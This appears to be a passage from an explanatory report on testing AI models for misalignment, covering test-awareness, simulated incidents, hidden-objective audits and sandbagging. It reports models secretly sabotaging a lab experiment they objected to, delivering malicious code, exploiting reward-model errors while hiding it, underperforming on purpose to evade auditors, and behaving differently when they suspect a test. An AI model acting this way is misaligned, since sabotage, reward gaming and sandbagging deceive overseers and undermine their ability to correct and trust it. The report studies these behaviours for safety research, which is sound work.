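AISI found signs of both. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of the simulated exercises, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the exercises, and nobody can tell how often it would have done so if it had thought the target was real. Mythos 5 suspected a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models suspected one much more often and attacked far less, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell whether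 these models are better behaved or better at spotting the test.

Knowing that a model suspects a test isn't enough to tell how the suspicion affects its behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. The model secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs, it mentioned that the scenario might be a test, and it sabotaged the work in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 8. The difference is far too small to show whether suspicion affected its behavior.

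The design of a simulation can affect the results as much as the model does. Anthropic and AISI both built simulations of the summer's incidents.

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 does worst in both tests. For the newer models, one test suggests serious misbehaviour in about a third of runs and the other almost none. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity. Its automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither column is a forecast of how often these models will attack anyone while working for customers.

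Records of real use are valuable because they show what a model did when its actions had real consequences and no tester had arranged the scene. But models can also mistake real use for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did while it was on the real internet. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion whenever their situation is unclear, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. AISI's researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model noted that the setting was fake.

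UK AISI acknowledges that its current methods of testing for sabotage might miss a sophisticated model that acts only when confident of success. Ordinary records would have the same gap until a good opportunity arose.

### A search for a hidden objective

If overseers can't determine a model's aim from its behaviour, they need other kinds of data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested which kinds help. They gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it within three days.

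The aim was to get high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed errors in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the errors and to hide this. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggests it had acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

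The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. That team was in much the same position as an outside overseer with access to a chatbot. It could collect as many conversations as it had time for, but collecting more did not help it find the objective.

This is weak evidence about training data in particular, because the fourth team also lacked the weights, and there was only one such team. The experiment may also exaggerate how much training data help, because training rarely leaves evidence as obvious as it did here. The invented documents described the errors in plain words, so a team could find the descriptions by searching for the right terms.

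Later studies support some of these doubts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI investigator solved the same puzzle 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many parallel attempts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 kinds of hidden behaviour across 56 models. The behaviours were easier to expose in models that had learned them from invented documents than in models that had learned them from examples. An AI investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts, which fits the argument that variety matters more than volume.

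The hardest case is a model that imitates a harmless one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI secretly trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed because the deceptive models imitated weaker ones. Further training on a correct example brought out the deceptive models' full ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform.

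Anthropic had far more to work with than the fourth team when it looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Its pre-release audit had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because the audit never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic later searched the training records and found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website was simulated, which was true in those cases. Anthropic did not find a definite cause in the records.

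A comparison between two versions of the model was more helpful. Before release, Anthropic had dropped some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. When researchers took a copy from midway through training and trained it on more of these tasks, its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is an experiment, like a replay, but the researchers changed the training instead of the evidence. AISI's researchers also suspected that training had favoured finishing the task, but they couldn't check because they had no information about the training.
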